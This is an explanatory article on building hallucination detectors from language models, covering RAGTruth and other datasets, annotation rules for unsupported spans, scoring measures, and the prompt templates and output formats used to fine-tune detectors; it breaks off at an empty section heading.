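# Fine-tuning language models to detect hallucinations: prompts, training data and strength as a baseline

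## What a hallucination detector does and how it is scored

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Some of what it writes has no basis in its source material, however fluent it sounds, and researchers call these passages hallucinations. A hallucination detector is a second program, now usually also a language model, that reads the source and the finished text and picks out the parts of the text that the source does not support.

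*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of nearly 18,000 model responses in which people marked the errors by hand. In one example, a model received a question about how to prepare for an ultrasound, along with a few web passages. According to one passage, 3D ultrasounds go best between weeks 20 and 32, and the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. The model's answer included the advice to book "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures". This wrongly gives the wider range for the best pictures, and annotators marked the quoted words as a conflict with the passage.

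The error is small and hard to catch. Both numbers in the faulty phrase occur in the passage, so a program that only matched words would miss it. The detector has to recognize that the range belongs to a different claim. One could even quibble with the annotators, since the passage gives the wider range as the way to get "good pictures", and the error is only the difference between "good" and "best".

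The web passages are the *context*, the source text, data or code that an answer should be based on. The answer is the *response*. The eleven marked words are an *unsupported span*, a stretch of the response that contradicts the context or has no basis in it. Much of the work on detectors concerns *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), which means fetching documents and placing them in the model's input before it answers. *Beyond Document Grounding* (Kovács, He and colleagues, 2026) instead uses program code and the output of software tools as context. Its detector also reads the user's request, because newly written code will not appear in the old files and the request may be the only thing that justifies it.

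### Support is not truth

A detector of this kind judges how a statement relates to a given body of evidence, not whether it is true. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, explain that the evidence may support a statement, contradict it or leave it undetermined, and that the statement may be true or false in each case.

Suppose a model describes a restaurant from a data record and adds that it takes credit cards, though the record doesn't mention payment. Niu and colleagues count the addition as a hallucination even if it is true, because models often get such details wrong when they supply them from memory. If the ultrasound passage had the weeks wrong and the response copied them faithfully, the response would be false but fully supported by the passage, so a detector should not flag it.

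This restriction makes the task manageable. A person can mark the ultrasound error by comparing the two texts, without knowing any obstetrics. Checking truth would require a reference for the facts as of a particular date. However, the detector offers no protection against a bad source. A detector's own knowledge can also cause mistakes, since a model that has learned elsewhere that the restaurant takes cards may fail to flag the sentence.

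### A verdict or a location

The simplest output is a yes or no for whether the response contains anything unsupported, which is enough for filtering. Niu and colleagues used a detector to choose between two answers, each from a different small model that hallucinated a lot. When they picked at random, 52.4% of the chosen answers contained unsupported content. Picking the answer with fewer spans flagged as unsupported reduced that to 41.1%.

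If a detector only judges an answer as a whole, a good answer is rejected for one bad phrase. Huang and Lane (2026) point out in *SHAM-Bench* that if the detector locates the faulty words, an editor or another program can keep the supported content and repair the rest. Locating the error matters even more in code, because one invented method name can break an otherwise correct program, and someone has to find it.

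Locations can be converted into a verdict by counting a response as flagged if the detector marks at least one span, but they cannot be recovered from a verdict alone. Spans also cannot capture every fault. When a user asks for all upcoming events and the response leaves out half of them, there are no faulty words to mark. *ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of answers written from tool output, therefore gives omissions a label for the whole response and no span. Omissions fall outside the definition of an unsupported span used here.

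There are two ways to turn a language model into a detector. The first is to instruct a general model to compare the response with the context and list what is unsupported. A model used this way, with no training for the task, is called a *prompted judge*. The second is to *fine-tune* a model, which means continuing its training on labelled examples. Here the examples are contexts and responses with the unsupported spans marked, and training adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) until it is likely to output the correct markings. Fine-tuning may change all the weights, as Niu and colleagues did with Llama-2-13B, which has 13 billion. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights fixed and trains only a small added set. Kovács and colleagues used it to train Qwen3.5-2B, which has two billion weights.

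### Scoring the verdict

Let F be the set of responses that the detector flags, and H the set in which annotators marked at least one unsupported span. Then

precision = |F ∩ H| / |F|

recall = |F ∩ H| / |H|

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where the bars count the members of a set. Precision is the share of the detector's alarms that were justified, and recall is the share of faulty responses that it caught. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a detector cannot make up for terrible precision with perfect recall.

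High recall can partly make up for low precision in an F1 score. Kovács and colleagues ran MiniCheck-7B, a published fact-checking model, on a test set of coding answers, about half of which contained an error. It reached a recall of 1.00, a precision of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.67. A detector that flagged every answer would get the same scores, so a response-level F1 means little unless the reader knows how common faulty responses are in the test set. Ivanov and colleagues define their response score as the average of the F1 for faulty responses and the F1 for clean ones. On a test set where half the responses are faulty, flagging everything scores only about 0.33 by this measure.

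### Scoring the location

For spans the usual unit is the character. Number the characters of the response from first to last. Let P be the set of positions the detector marks and G the set the annotators marked. Su, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, write the measure, which they take over from the RAGTruth work, as

precision = |P ∩ G| / |P|

recall = |P ∩ G| / |G|

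with F1 computed from the two as before. It simplifies to 2|P ∩ G| / (|P| + |G|).

In the ultrasound case, the annotated span has 58 characters, counting spaces. If a detector marks only "20 and 32 weeks", which has 15 characters, all 15 lie inside the annotated span, so precision is 15/15 = 1.0. Recall is 15/58, or 0.26. F1 is therefore only 30/73, or 0.41, even though the detector marked the numbers that are wrong.

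A cruder detector that marks the whole line, from "For 3D ultrasounds" to "pictures", scores higher. It covers 103 characters, including all 58 that the annotators marked, so recall is 1.0, precision is 58/103, or 0.56, and F1 is 0.72. Character F1 measures overlap without regard to which words carry the error, and the long marking is closer in length to the annotators' marking than the short one is.

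Other measures score the same two markings differently. The strictest counts a match only when the boundaries are identical. Ivanov and colleagues count a span as found when its overlap with the annotated span, divided by the total length the two cover together, exceeds 0.75. Belikova and Rykov propose a measure that gives full credit to any marking that falls inside an annotated span.

| Measure | Detector marks "20 and 32 weeks" | Detector marks the whole line |
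| --- | --- | --- |
| Character precision | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Character recall | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| Character F1 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Identical boundaries | 0 | 0 |
| Overlap above 0.75 | 0 (overlap 0.26) | 0 (overlap 0.56) |
| Marking lies inside the annotated span | 1.00 | 0 |

None of these measures is the correct one. The containment measure in the last row looks generous to the careful detector, but it would also give a perfect score to a detector that flagged only a single character inside each annotated span. Its inventors show this and recommend reporting containment alongside an overlap measure.

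This matters quite a lot in practice, because people do not agree on boundaries either. Belikova and Rykov took 154 English answers from Mu-SHROOM, a public competition dataset in which about eleven people marked each answer. They scored each annotator's markings against the majority of the others, as if that annotator were a detector. The average character F1 was 0.65, so a detector with a perfect score on such data would agree with the majority far better than a typical annotator does. Among pairs of annotators who both marked something but not the same thing, 22% had the same number of spans, with one person's markings nested inside the other's, much like the 15 characters inside the 58.

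Detectors show the same pattern. Huang and Lane examined GPT-5-mini as a prompted judge on a mixture of six kinds of task and found that the spans it marked overlapped 74.9% of the annotated spans. Many of its apparent errors were therefore disagreements about where a span starts and stops. We cannot tell from a low span score alone whether a detector missed the errors or marked different boundaries for them.

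The verdict score can mislead in the other direction, by hiding how poorly a detector locates errors. On the ToolHACE test set, one trained detector built on the small model Llama 3.2 1B averaged an F1 of 91 (out of 100) at response level, which measures whether it can tell that something is wrong. It averaged only 31 at span level, which measures whether it can show where, though that dataset's standard for spans is strict.

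### From one response to a whole dataset

The usual span score for a dataset is computed from character totals across all responses: the characters the detector marked, the characters annotated as hallucinated, and the overlap between the two. Precision, recall and F1 are calculated from these totals, so long spans count more than short ones.

*LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) includes another RAGTruth example, an answer about statistics in which the third quartile splits off the "highest 75%" of the data, where the passage has the lowest 75%. The annotated span is only those two words, 11 characters. A dataset containing this answer and the ultrasound answer would have 69 annotated characters. A detector that marks the ultrasound span exactly and misses the quartile error would get a pooled F1 of 0.91, while one that does the reverse would get 0.28. Each finds one of the two errors,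 and it is hard to argue that the quartile error is less serious.

The alternative is to compute F1 for each response and average the results. The two detectors then tie at 0.5, but this method needs a rule for scoring a detector that correctly marks nothing in a response without errors. Pooled F1 gives no credit for such a response and only penalizes false alarms on it. Huang and Lane average F1 across responses and evidently give full marks in this case. For a Llama-2-13B detector trained on RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues report a pooled span F1 of 0.388 on the corpus's news summaries, while Huang and Lane report 0.835 for such a detector on the same kind of summaries. Most of those summaries contain no unsupported span, so the averaging probably accounts for much of the gap.

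Even two pooled scores may not have been calculated in exactly the same way. The code published with RAGTruth doesn't include the span measure, so Kovács and Recski had to write their own. Comparisons between detectors are most reliable when one team ran all of them on the same responses with the same scoring program.

### The choice between training and asking

A prompted judge can be set up in an afternoon. A fine-tuned detector needs thousands of labelled examples and a training run, and general models keep improving in the meantime. Published comparisons of the two are mixed. On coding answers, Kovács and colleagues measured a span F1 of 0.60 for their small trained detector and at most 0.22 for much larger prompted judges. Huang and Lane found that trained detectors did well on the kind of text they were trained on but often poorly on other kinds, while a prompted judge was more consistent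 across tasks. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) also reports that a basic prompted judge is competitive with specialised methods. These results leave open when training a detector works better than prompting a stronger general model.

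## What counts as an unsupported span

A fine-tuned detector learns its rule for what counts as a hallucination from the labels, including the parts that annotators settled arbitrarily. If they marked true but unsourced statements as hallucinations, the detector will flag such statements too, and a benchmark with the same labels will score those flags as correct. RAGTruth's rule is the obvious one to examine closely, since both Niu and colleagues and Kovács and Recski trained their detectors on that dataset.

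### The RAGTruth corpus

Niu and colleagues gave language models three tasks. The models answered 989 everyday questions from MS MARCO, a collection of web search queries, using three retrieved passages for each. They wrote overviews of 1,033 restaurants and nightlife businesses from Yelp data records with up to three customer reviews each. They also summarized 943 news articles. The six models, all from 2023, were GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 from OpenAI, Mistral-7B-Instruct, and the chat versions of Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. Each model responded to every input, for a total of 17,790 responses.

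Annotators found unsupported content in 7,664 of the RAGTruth responses, or 43.1%, and marked 14,289 spans. About 69% of the business overviews contain at least one span, against roughly 30% of the answers and summaries, and the overviews account for 65% of all spans. GPT-4 made errors in 406 of its 2,965 responses and Mistral in 1,953. The Llama and Mistral models together produced 93% of the spans, so a detector trained on RAGTruth learns mostly from those models' mistakes in describing restaurants and bars.

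The annotators had degrees in English, communications or a related field and earned $25 an hour. Each saw the source and all six responses on one page. Two people labelled every response independently, and a third review followed if their labels differed considerably. Niu and colleagues reported agreement between the two of 91.8% for whole responses and 78.8% for spans.

### Four types of error

Annotators also sorted each span into one of four types. A *conflict* changes something in the source, while *baseless information* adds something to it. Either can be evident (easy to check) or subtle (requiring some judgement). The table paraphrases examples from the RAGTruth paper.

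| Type | Source | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evident conflict | Most of the 500 injured people went to Kathmandu by road | The team airlifted 500 injured people |
| Subtle conflict | Tables are hard to get because the restaurant is always crowded | The restaurant is in a crowded area |
| Evident baseless information | A couple divorced in 1968 | The couple divorced but later reconciled |
| Subtle baseless information | Stir in onions | Stir in cooked onions |

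The line between evident and subtle is not very sharp. Another example of subtle baseless information in the paper is a happy hour "daily from 4 pm to 7 pm", where the source only praised the happy hour. Inventing the times seems about as blatant as inventing a reconciliation.

Researchers often drop the types when training a detector. Kovács and Recski reduced them to a yes or no for each token, and the Llama-2-13B detector that Niu and colleagues trained lists spans without naming a type. The types still help show what a detector has learned. The Llama-2-13B detector recovered 55.8% of the characters in evident baseless spans but only 2.5% of those in subtle conflicts. GPT-4-turbo, as a prompted judge, recovered 63.4% of the characters in subtle conflicts, though it also flagged much correct text. Conflicts are much less common in the corpus than baseless information, so the trained detector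 presumably saw few subtle ones.

### True statements, empty fields and small inferences

Annotators added a flag, *implicit_true*, to spans that had no basis in the source but might well be true, like the remark about credit cards in the restaurant description. The flag lets anyone who prefers a more lenient rule remove these spans. It covers 1,928 spans, or 13.5% of the total, and is much more common in question answering (29% of spans) than in summaries (8%). Models evidently add correct general knowledge when they answer questions, which some users might welcome.

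An empty field can be read as "no" or as "unknown". For example, a Yelp record might list outdoor seating as true, false or null (no value). If a response says that the restaurant has no outdoor seating and the field is false, the record supports the statement. If the field is null, RAGTruth's annotators marked the statement as evident baseless information and added the flag *due_to_null*. Niu and colleagues argue that the records normally express "no" as false or as the word itself, so null should mean unknown, and they put this rule into their detection prompts. But in many databases a blank does mean "no" in practice, and someone used to those could reasonably have treated the statement as supported.

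This decision about null fields affects 1,642 spans, or 11.5% of the corpus, all of them in business overviews. It matters most for GPT-4, because 209 of its 354 spans on that task come from null fields. Under the published rule, GPT-4 has only slightly fewer spans than GPT-3.5-turbo, which has 384. If null meant "no", GPT-4 would have 145 and GPT-3.5-turbo 315. Lenient rules on both questions would remove as much as a quarter of all the spans in RAGTruth, and a detector trained on the remainder would learn not to flag those statements.

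Inference is harder to separate out, and RAGTruth has no flag for it. Its definition of subtle baseless information includes "inferred details", yet the prompt Niu and colleagues wrote for judge models exempts anything that can be inferred from the source. The annotators probably distinguished fair inferences from excessive ones, and a detector has to learn that distinction from examples such as the cooked onions.

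The guidelines for TRIVIA+, the question-answering dataset introduced in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, are more explicit. Annotators may accept arithmetic, paraphrase and conclusions that follow from the text. For example, an article saying that a company will pick, pack and ship products and provide customer service supports the statement that the company handles fulfillment logistics. Annotators may also look up general terms online, but not facts about particular people, dates or events. In one example, the article quotes a man named Docter on a fifth *Toy Story* film, and the answer calls him Pixar's Chief Creative Officer. Under the guidelines, that title is unsupported because the article never gives it.

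Even a rule like that doesn't settle every case. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) discusses an article on the golfer Jack Nicklaus, who "became the youngest person to wear a green jacket in 1963" and later collected his sixth. A model's summary credits him with six wins at the Masters Tournament. Readers who know that the winner receives a green jacket will see this as a paraphrase, while others will see a new fact. It is unclear whether "green jacket" is a general term that an annotator may look up or a fact about a particular event.

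Ding and colleagues therefore introduced a separate label, *Out-Dependent*, for sentences that follow from the document only with outside knowledge. Of their 2,044 summary sentences, about 9% got this label and about 15% were clearly unfaithful. So, at least in summaries, there is more than one disputed case for every two clear errors.

### Where a span begins and ends

In the Kathmandu example, only the word "airlifted" is wrong. An annotator could mark that word or the whole clause, and RAGTruth includes both short and long spans. In the ultrasound answer, annotators marked eleven words, though marking the two numbers might have been enough. In the answer about quartiles, they marked only "highest 75%".

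Kovács and colleagues keep their spans as narrow as possible. If a line of code calls `torch.cuda.set_active_device(gpu)` and the method does not exist, they label only `set_active_device`, because the rest of the call is fine. They could be this precise because they had a model insert most of the errors and knew exactly which characters it had changed. They still tightened 235 boundaries when they reviewed 2,038 of their test examples. A detector that has learned this narrow rule would lose recall on RAGTruth's longer spans even if it found every error.

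One way around the problem is to label whole sentences. Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, had annotators mark spans but scored detectors by sentence because span boundaries are subjective. But a sentence often mixes supported and unsupported claims. In a worked example of TRIVIA+ labelling, one sentence of an answer about the Battle of Gettysburg correctly gives the location and adds that there were over 50,000 casualties. The casualty figure isn't in the article, so the whole sentence counts as unsupported, even though the location is correct.

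### The same sentence under other schemes

TRIVIA+ labels each sentence Supported, Contradicted, Not Mentioned or Supplementary. Supplementary covers remarks that do not pertain to the question, such as "The answer is based on my understanding of the article", rather than useful extra detail. Annotators use it only when no other label applies. Supported and Supplementary sentences count as faithful. A response takes the strictest label among its sentences, so a single Not Mentioned sentence makes it unfaithful.

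Mishra and colleagues defined six types of hallucination for a detector called FAVA. Annotators compared statements with relevant documents they found on the web, not with a fixed context. Three types are contradictions: a wrong entity, such as a false birth date for the footballer Lionel Messi; a wrong relation, such as Messi acquiring the club Paris Saint-Germain; and a sentence that is wrong throughout. The others are *invented* (Messi's "famous airplane kick"), *subjective* (the best player in the world) and *unverifiable* (he likes singing for his family). If a summary accurately repeated one of these claims from an article, the article would fully support the summary, but the claim would still be wrong or unverifiable under FAVA's scheme.

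Kovács and colleagues combined distinctions from RAGTruth, FAVA and earlier work on code. Their three categories are contradiction, unsupported addition and fabricated reference. A fabricated reference is a method, section or other named thing that does not exist in the evidence. Each span also gets one of 13 subcategories for the kind of content affected: entity, temporal, numerical, relational, identifier, value, section, attribute, claim, behavior, subjective, elaboration or unspecified.

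The restaurant response from earlier states that the place accepts credit cards, although the data record has no payment information. If the restaurant does accept them, the definitions would give roughly the following labels.

| Scheme | Evidence | Unit | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAGTruth | The data record and reviews | Span | Baseless information, flagged implicit_true |
| TRIVIA+ | The data record and reviews | Sentence | Not Mentioned |
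| FAVA | The web | Span | No error, if a search confirms it |
| Kovács and colleagues | The request and the context | Span | Unsupported addition, perhaps "claim" or "attribute" |
| Ding and colleagues | The context, then outside sources | Sentence | Out-Dependent |

If the restaurant turned out to accept only cash, the FAVA label would change to an error and the last label to *Fabricated*. TRIVIA+ annotators would still choose *Not Mentioned*, because the record would be the same. A detector trained on FAVA-style labels and tested on RAGTruth is therefore partly being tested on a labeling rule it wasn't trained on.

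Annotators seem to find it harder to agree on an error's type than on its presence. FAVA's annotators reached 75.1% agreement on whether a sentence contained an error and 60.3% on its exact type. Kovács and colleagues' detector had a span F1 of 0.689 on their full test set. This fell to 0.585 when a span also needed the right category, and to 0.468 when it needed the right subcategory. They note that the labels claim, elaboration, value and relational can overlap in ordinary prose. It is hard to say which of these a person would pick for the credit card sentence.

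### Annotator agreement and the ceiling on scores

RAGTruth's 91.8% and 78.8% do not set upper limits on the F1 scores that a detector could meaningfully reach, for several reasons.

An agreement rate includes all the responses that both annotators consider clean, and F1 ignores these. Suppose two annotators each flag a share *p* of the responses and disagree about a share *d*. Both of them then flag *p* − *d*/2. If we score one annotator against the other, precision and recall both equal this overlap divided by *p*, so

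F1 = 1 − *d* / (2*p*)

In RAGTruth, the disagreement rate *d* is 0.082 and the share of faulty responses *p* is about 0.431, which gives an F1 of 0.90. If only 10% of responses were faulty, the same 91.8% agreement would give an F1 of 0.59. This calculation can't be done for spans, because Niu and colleagues do not say how they computed the 78.8% span-level agreement.

A benchmark compares the detector with a final label, which is often more accurate than one person's judgement. For TRIVIA+, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time after training, but when two of them agreed, they were right 89% of the time. A detector could legitimately beat a typical annotator by making fewer careless mistakes.

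Agreement can also overstate the quality of the labels, because two people who overlook the same error still agree. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when others re-annotated 408 RAGTruth responses, the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues then re-annotated the test set more broadly. A language model disagreed with the original labels on 1,546 of 2,675 responses, and two of the authors reviewed each of these. The new labels contain 1.68 times as many faulty responses and 3.1 times as many spans. If we score the original labels against the new ones as if they were a detector's output, their response-level F1 can be at most 2 / (1 + 1.68), or about 0.75.

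Some of the new spans mark errors that the earlier annotators overlooked. One source reported 100 people ill, 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the response had "100 passengers and 5 crew". Another response changed "Joe Doe" to "John Doe". But 39% of the new spans, the largest group, are unsupported generalizations, and another 18% are inferences stated as fact. The new annotators may just have been stricter about these, in which case the 0.75 partly compares two annotation rules. They were also preparing a test for their own detector.

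Yu and colleagues tested LettuceDetect, which Kovács and Recski trained on the original labels, against the new labels. The new annotators agreed with 91% of the responses it flagged (response-level precision of 0.91), but it missed 45% of the responses they considered faulty (recall of 0.55). One would expect this from a detector that had learned to mark spans as sparingly as the original annotators did.

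Test labels can also inflate a detector's score. In an experiment in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, researchers replaced the human test labels of TRIVIA+ with a language model's verdicts. The F1 of a judge prompted with three worked examples rose from 0.69 to 0.93. The judge had not changed, but it tended to make the same judgments as the model that wrote the labels. When the researchers instead replaced 15% of the human labels with those of dissenting annotators, the judge's F1 fell to 0.64, and when they flipped 15% at random, it fell to 0.61.

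A detector trained on one team's annotations can pick up that team's habits, and may match their labels more closely than another careful person would. The most useful comparison would be the score of a new annotator who knows the guidelines but had no part in the labelling. A score above that annotator's may only mean that the detector has learned what the team tended to count as unsupported.

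## The prompts and output formats used for training

A generative detector writes its findings as text, so each training example pairs an input with the exact text the detector should write. Researchers build the inputs from a template, a fixed set of instructions with slots for the context and the response. The output format limits what the detector can report, and the instructions do not always match the labels.

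### The RAGTruth template

Niu and colleagues wrote one version of their template for each of the three RAGTruth tasks. The version for summaries starts with the news article, followed by the summary. Short definitions of conflict and baseless information come next, and the first covers only direct contradictions. Finally, the model must list the hallucinated spans in JSON, a text format that other programs can read. For the ultrasound answer, the correct output would be:

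`{"hallucination list": ["between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures"]}`

A response without errors gets an empty list, `{"hallucination list": []}`. This is by far the most common correct output, because most responses in the corpus contain no errors. The format also makes the verdict depend on a single step. A language model generates text from left to right, so immediately after the opening bracket it must either close the list or start a quotation, before it has written anything about the evidence.

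The question-answering version puts the question first, then the passages and the answer. The data-to-text version replaces the article with the business record and adds a one-line rule that "null" or "None" means unknown. The other versions don't need this rule because news articles and web passages have no null fields.

Niu and colleagues present these templates as prompts for GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. They say only that their fine-tuned Llama-2-13B received "proper instructions", which were presumably the same. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (Yamada and Arase, 2026) did use this prompt to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B as a detector. It also corrected a typo in the original, which defines a conflict as a "direct contraction".

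The two definitions are narrower than the rule that the annotators followed. The prompt describes conflict as "direct" opposition, which is how Niu and colleagues define an evident conflict, and it doesn't cover subtle conflicts like the restaurant "in a crowded area". It also exempts inferences, which the annotators sometimes marked. A prompted judge has only the prompt, while a trained detector also learns from the labels, which may explain some of its advantage. The narrow wording does not seem to have hurt GPT-4-turbo's detection of subtle conflicts, though, because the model found far more of them than the trained detector did.

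The output doesn't include error types, so Niu and colleagues could calculate recall for each type but not precision. A false alarm has no type in either the labels or the output, so it can't be counted against any particular type.

### Lynx: reasons and a verdict

Lynx is a detector that Patronus AI fine-tuned from Llama 3, in sizes of 8 and 70 billion weights. Its prompt template contains a question, a document and an answer. To be faithful, the answer must not contradict the document or add information that isn't in it. Lynx writes its reasoning as bullet points, then a score of PASS if the answer is faithful or FAIL if it is not. Because the reasoning comes first, the model can use it when writing the score, which the RAGTruth format does not allow.

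The template also has a note that the question does not count as background information. This is a sensible precaution because questions can contain false assumptions. For example, someone might ask why a restaurant stopped taking credit cards when it never took them.

A FAIL label does not specify what is wrong with an answer. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. Its developers ran the larger Lynx model on 2,989 answers. Lynx caught almost every hallucination but also gave a FAIL to incomplete answers and refusals, and its precision ranged from 0.36 to 0.57 across the experiment's arms. The developers therefore had GPT-5 reread every failed answer and classify it as a contradiction, unsupported addition, omission, refusal or unclear. They counted only the first two as hallucinations.

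Lynx wrote reasons for each of these verdicts, but a program can't easily count reasons written as free text. A format that required a quotation might have prevented some of the false alarms, because a refusal has no unsupported words to quote. The format was probably not the only cause, though, because the developers also tried gpt-oss-120b, a general model from OpenAI, and it too labelled refusals and omissions as hallucinations.

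### One prompt for every kind of source

Kovács and colleagues trained their detector with one prompt for code, tool output, scientific papers, software documentation, Wikipedia pages and two older datasets, including RAGTruth. The instructions come first here, followed by the user's request, the context and the answer. They name the context as "the only trusted evidence". The detector must quote each unsupported span verbatim and assign it one category and one subcategory. For the ultrasound answer, an output in the narrow style of that dataset might be:

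`{"hallucinated_spans": [{"text": "20 and 32", "category": "contradiction", "subcategory": "temporal"}]}`

The subcategory "numerical" would be just as defensible.

A prompt this general cannot be accurate for every source. It defines an unsupported addition as something "the context never states", but new code never appears in the old files, so a literal reader would flag almost every correct coding answer. The request could count as part of the context, but the prompt doesn't specify this. Kovács and colleagues report that prompted judges often flagged correct new code, and that a prompt written for code helped only a little. The trained detector used the same general wording and did far better, so it must have learned from the labels that new code is acceptable when the user requests it.

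The prompt also lacks RAGTruth's line about null values, although the training data includes RAGTruth's restaurant records. The detector would have to learn that rule from the labels too. It reached a response-level F1 of 0.818 on RAGTruth, against 0.787 for the Llama-2-13B detector, which suggests that the missing line did no great harm. The evidence is weak, though, because the two detectors differ in base model and training data, and the scores cover all RAGTruth responses, not just those with empty fields.

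| | Niu and colleagues | Lynx | Kovács and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict on the whole response | Implied by an empty or filled list | PASS or FAIL | Implied by an empty or filled list |
| Location of the error | Quotation | Only if the reasoning mentions it | Quotation |
| Type of error | No | Only in free text | Category and subcategory |
| Reasons | No | Yes, before the verdict | Only for code |
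| Omissions | No | FAIL, with no separate label | No |
| Which of two identical phrases is wrong | No | Only in free text | Only for code, in free text |
| Degree of confidence | No | No | No |

Other formats use graded scores. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (Sardana, 2025) compared several detectors, including Prometheus 2, a fine-tuned judge that writes feedback and then a score from 1 to 5. Its prompt includes a rubric that describes what each score means, and Sardana adjusted the rubric for each dataset. HHEM, a detector from Vectara, takes two texts with no instructions and returns a number between 0 and 1. Given the source "I am in the United States" and the response "I am in California", it returns 0.3, meaning that the response is probably unsupported. Such scores let users decide how cautious the detector should be, but they do not show where the error is.

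### From a quotation to character positions

Span-level F1 requires character positions, but a generative detector outputs only quotations. An evaluation program therefore has to read the JSON, search the response for each quotation and mark any matching characters. In the ultrasound answer, the phrase the annotators marked runs from the 46th to the 103rd character of its line.

The search fails if the detector does not copy exactly. If it wrote "from 20 to 32 weeks" in place of "between 20 and 32 weeks", the program would find no match and give no credit for the span. The verdict would also be ambiguous, because the detector would have listed an error but the program would have marked no characters. Kovács and colleagues saw inexact quotations when they tested a reasoning model as a prompted judge on answers that described an edit to a file in words. A looser search could accept the most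 similar passage, at the risk of marking the wrong one. Training should make inexact copies rarer, since every quotation in the training outputs is an exact copy of part of the response.

Repeated phrases cause a different problem, because a detector can score badly even when it quotes the error exactly. Suppose an article reports 12 dead and 21 injured, and the summary reads "The fire killed 12 people and injured 12". The unsupported span is the second "12". If the detector quotes "12" and a program marks only the first match, it marks the correct death toll instead of the error, and F1 is 0. If the program marks both matches, precision is 0.5, recall is 1.0 and F1 is 0.67. The detector could avoid the ambiguity by quoting "injured 12", but that is 10 characters for a 2-character error, so F1 would be only 0.33. Character F1 is therefore higher for the ambiguous quotation than for the clear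 one, provided that the program marks every match.

Narrow labels like those of Kovács and colleagues are probably more prone to this problem than RAGTruth's longer spans, because short strings recur more often. When they had a model insert errors, they discarded any edit whose original words occurred more than once in the answer, but the new words can still match something elsewhere. For example, changing a unique "21" to "12" would produce the sentence about the fire. The label would record the error's position, but the training output would omit it because it is only a quotation.

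A missing bracket is enough to make the whole JSON output unreadable. Quotation marks inside a quoted span need a backslash before them, and program code contains many quotation marks. The output may also hit a length limit. The sample code from Patronus AI stops Lynx after 600 tokens, so a long explanation could reach the limit before Lynx writes its score. Whoever runs the evaluation needs a rule for such cases. The easiest is to treat unreadable output as an empty list, but then a failed output is counted as if the model had found no hallucinations. Some software restricts the model to tokens that keep the JSON valid, which prevents missing brackets but not inexact quotations.

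A token classifier avoids all of these problems because it labels each token in place. Kovács and colleagues also trained one, and a program joins neighbouring flagged tokens into spans. The basic classifier can't name the type of error, so they had to add a second component. The combined system was less accurate at typed detection than the generative detector.

After locating the quotations, the program has to compare them with the annotators' spans, and the method of comparison also affects the score. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 general models on HaluCheck, a benchmark made mostly by altering correct texts. The models' average span F1 was 44.4 out of 100 when any overlap between a quotation and a true span counted as a match, but 36.8 when another language model judged whether the two referred to the same error. Both methods ranked the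 models very similarly (a correlation of 0.97), so the choice matters mainly when comparing scores from different papers.

### Prompts that give away the label

Training rewards a detector for producing the right output, regardless of how it gets there. If the prompts for faulty examples differ from those for clean ones, the detector can learn to look for that difference and ignore the response, a problem researchers call label leakage.

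Kovács and colleagues faced this risk with their code examples because they wanted the detector to add a short explanation to each span. The explanations presumably came from the model that had inserted the errors, so only faulty examples would have had one. If the researchers had requested explanations only for those examples, as would have been natural, and used the ordinary prompt for clean ones, the word "explanation" in the prompt would have identified every faulty example. A detector could then have reached a perfect verdict score in training by checking for that word, and would only have had to learn which words to quote.

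Such a detector would flag nothing with the ordinary prompt and everything with the explanation prompt. It would be useless in practice, where users don't know in advance which answers are faulty and use a single prompt for all of them. Kovács and colleagues avoided this by requesting explanations for all code examples, both clean and faulty. The correct output for a clean example is still an empty list.

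A prompt can correlate with the label without leaking it. RAGTruth's line about null values appears only with restaurant records, and 69% of the overviews written from those records contain an error. A detector that flagged every response whose prompt included that line, regardless of what the response said, would have a precision of 0.69, a recall of 0.56 and an F1 of 0.61 over the whole corpus. But the choice of template depends only on the task, which a user also knows before checking an answer. The same clue will therefore be available when the detector is in use, and it is a problem only if the error rates change. The explanation request would have depended on the label itself, which a user doesn't have.

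### Removing examples and the "uncertain" option

Prompts for untrained judges often contain parts that serve no purpose in training. The HaluCheck prompt for factual texts includes three worked examples. The first is a correct sentence about Paris, and the second has two mistakes about Einstein's Nobel Prize. The third concerns a literary prize for an obscure novelist, and the right output for it is "uncertain". (In this part of HaluCheck the model checks claims against real-world facts, not against a given context, but the design problem is the same.)

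Qiu and colleagues removed the three examples and the "uncertain" option from the prompt before they fine-tuned two Qwen3 models. They say they wanted the models to make direct yes-or-no judgements. The labels in HaluCheck are all yes or no, so a model trained with the "uncertain" option would have learned never to choose it, and the example answered "uncertain" would have contradicted the training labels. The other two examples would have made every input longer and added little to the 5,000 labelled ones in each training set.

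With this change, models can no longer get the half credit that the benchmark gives for answering "uncertain". Before training, Qwen3-14B gave that answer for about 18% of the English texts about real entities. After training, it has to give a definite answer for all of them. Qwen3-8B lost little because it had almost never answered "uncertain".

Qwen3 models normally write their reasoning between two special markers before they answer. Qiu and colleagues added these markers to the training outputs because they were concerned that training without them would weaken the models' ability to reason.

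### How much the wording matters

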